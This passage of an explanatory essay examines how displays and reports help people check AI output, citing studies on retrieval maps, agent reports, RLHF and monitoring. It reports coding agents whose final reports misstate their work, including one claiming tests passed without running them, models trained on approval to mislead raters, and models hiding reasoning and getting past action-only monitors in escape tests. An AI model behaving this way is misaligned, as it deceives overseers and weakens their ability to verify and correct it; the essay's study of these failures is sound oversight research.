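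In interviews before the experiment, people described long exchanges with agents in which they typed little more than "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". A record of their clicks and messages would overstate how closely they were involved. Judging an interactive display by how much people use it has the same problem.

### Showing what the AI retrieved

An agent or chatbot that searches a company's files may make mistakes because it read the wrong documents. Showing people what it retrieved might reveal this even when the answer reads well. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a chatbot that answered questions about an invented company with around 10,000 emails, files and other items. Beside the chat, a map grouped the items by topic and highlighted the ones the chatbot had used. People could open the highlighted items or drag a group of items into the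 chat to change what the answer drew on.

The map showed what the chatbot had left out as well as what it had found. If someone asked for a summary of everything about marketing and the marketing area stayed dark, the gap was obvious. This addresses a weakness of citations, which point readers only to the sources the AI selected.

The only count of errors caught is for mix-ups between people with the same name. The chatbot repeatedly treated different employees with the same name, such as Liam Johnson, as one person, and 10 of the 14 participants noticed this by looking at the files. The researchers give no comparable count for the chatbot without the map. All participants also used the version without the map first, so they had more practice by the time they saw the map.

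The rest of the evidence comes from participants' own reports that they felt more in control, trusted the system more and were more confident in its answers. The researchers regard this as a benefit of transparency, and it could be, but they didn't measure whether the extra trust was in correct answers. They also observed that people checked less when a question felt simple, and that this impression was often wrong.

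*VArify* describes a more elaborate system for food scientists. After seeing students check only a few entries in plain tables before accepting answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the tables with a graph linking foods, chemicals and diseases. They also hid the answer until users had seen a summary of the retrieved evidence and ticked a box confirming that they had reviewed it.

Six people with experience in food science tried the system, and some found problems with its results. One doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric, and opened the source, which described an experiment where researchers had injected curcumin into the berries. The same person wondered why so few foods were linked to heart disease and found that the system had searched for pulmonary heart disease, a narrower condition.

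In both cases, the participant searched because of something they already knew. The display let them follow up a suspicion, but it's less clear that it would have raised one in somebody who knew nothing about blueberries. The researchers point out that if a fact is missing from the retrieved evidence and the user doesn't know it either, the display won't show that it's missing.

The study had no comparison group and no planted errors, and the researchers say it doesn't show that people checked better or overrelied on the AI less. Delaying the answer had mixed results. One participant looked through the graph before ticking the box, another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. An AI also wrote the summary that people saw first. If the summary and the answer both left out an important finding, people might start their review unaware of it.

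### When the AI writes the display

In all of these studies, people designed the display and chose what it showed, but that may become less common. In *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can already create graphics directly, without the charting software people normally use. An agent could therefore finish a task and build a custom page of charts, filters and explanations to go with it.

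Such a page could suit the task much better than a general-purpose dashboard. But the designer of a fixed dashboard chose its fields before anyone knew the result, so if the number of failed tests is missing, the reviewer sees an empty space. An agent that designs a new page each time can leave out the field, and then nothing on the page shows the reviewer that the number is missing.

Interactive controls don't solve this problem, because they can only rearrange or reveal what the agent put on the page. A reviewer could try every filter and button without reaching any independent evidence.

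Written reports by AI agents can leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents. They compared each agent's final message with a log of its actions that the surrounding software had recorded independently. On average, the message referred to only 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims about them.

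A useful report has to leave out most routine steps, so the low figure isn't alarming. The finding about agents that changed course is more worrying. On average, they abandoned about 28% of the steps in their stated plans. The further their actions departed from the plan, the more the final report resembled the plan instead of the actions (ρ = .55, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The measure is rough, because it sorts everything into six types of action, such as reading and writing, and reports contain few claims. But a flowchart based on such a report could show an orderly process that the agent never followed. People in the design study accepted wrong results for that kind of reason.

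Some claims had no visible basis. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but according to the log, it had only searched the test files and never run them. The tests might have passed if the agent had run them, but a green tick beside "tests pass" would have had no evidence to support it.

An obvious remedy is to have a second AI check each claim against the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model this way and tested it on 99 claims that one of them or a colleague also judged by hand.

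The person judged that the log supported 36 of the claims, while the model marked 66 as supported. If the model's verdicts had appeared as green ticks, 37 of the 66 would have been next to claims the person considered unsupported. The sample wasn't typical of all claims, and a stronger model might do better. But a tick from a second AI is independent evidence only if someone has tested how often that AI is right.

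### Training on human approval

An AI doesn't need to intend to mislead anyone for its displays to become misleading. Developers train many models partly on human ratings, so that the kinds of answer people approve of become more common. The average approval that a model receives is

approval = q × a + (1 − q) × b

where q is the share of its answers that are correct, a is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and b is the share of wrong answers that they approve. b is the raters' rate of overreliance.

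Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They therefore approve 70% of all its answers. Training could raise this to 80% by making 80% of the answers correct, or by making the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them. The overall approval rate would be the same in both cases, and making wrong answers more convincing may be easier on difficult tasks.

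In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and people approved wrong answers more often. The models are old, and the answers were text and code, not interactive displays. But the training works the same way in any format. If people rate displays by how clear and thorough they look, training will favour displays that look that way.

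The votes on Search Arena suggest how this could happen. Voters gave an answer almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones, so training a model on those votes would do little to make its links relevant.

Later work confirms that an AI can argue well for something false, although it doesn't test the effect of training. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated whether 20 statements were true, read feedback from an AI and could then revise their ratings. Some of the feedback was deliberately deceptive. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations or wrong verdicts without explanations did. Explanations with faulty logic were less persuasive, which fits Kim and colleagues' results for self-contradictory explanations. But training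 on approval would also tend to remove the visible flaws that help people notice errors.

### Reasoning that never appears

Tools such as ReasonDiag can diagram an AI's reasoning only if the AI writes it out. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A diagram of such a model's reasoning might be short because the problem was easy or because the model did most of the work without writing it down, and a reviewer would have no way to tell which.

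A record of actions avoids part of this problem, because software outside the model can keep the record. But actions can be hard to interpret without knowing the reasons for them. In the institute's tests, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, and recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

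Reviewers can still check the results of many tasks without knowing how the AI reached them, for example by running tests or looking up a ticket price. This is harder when the result is a long report or a large program, which is when people most want a summary.
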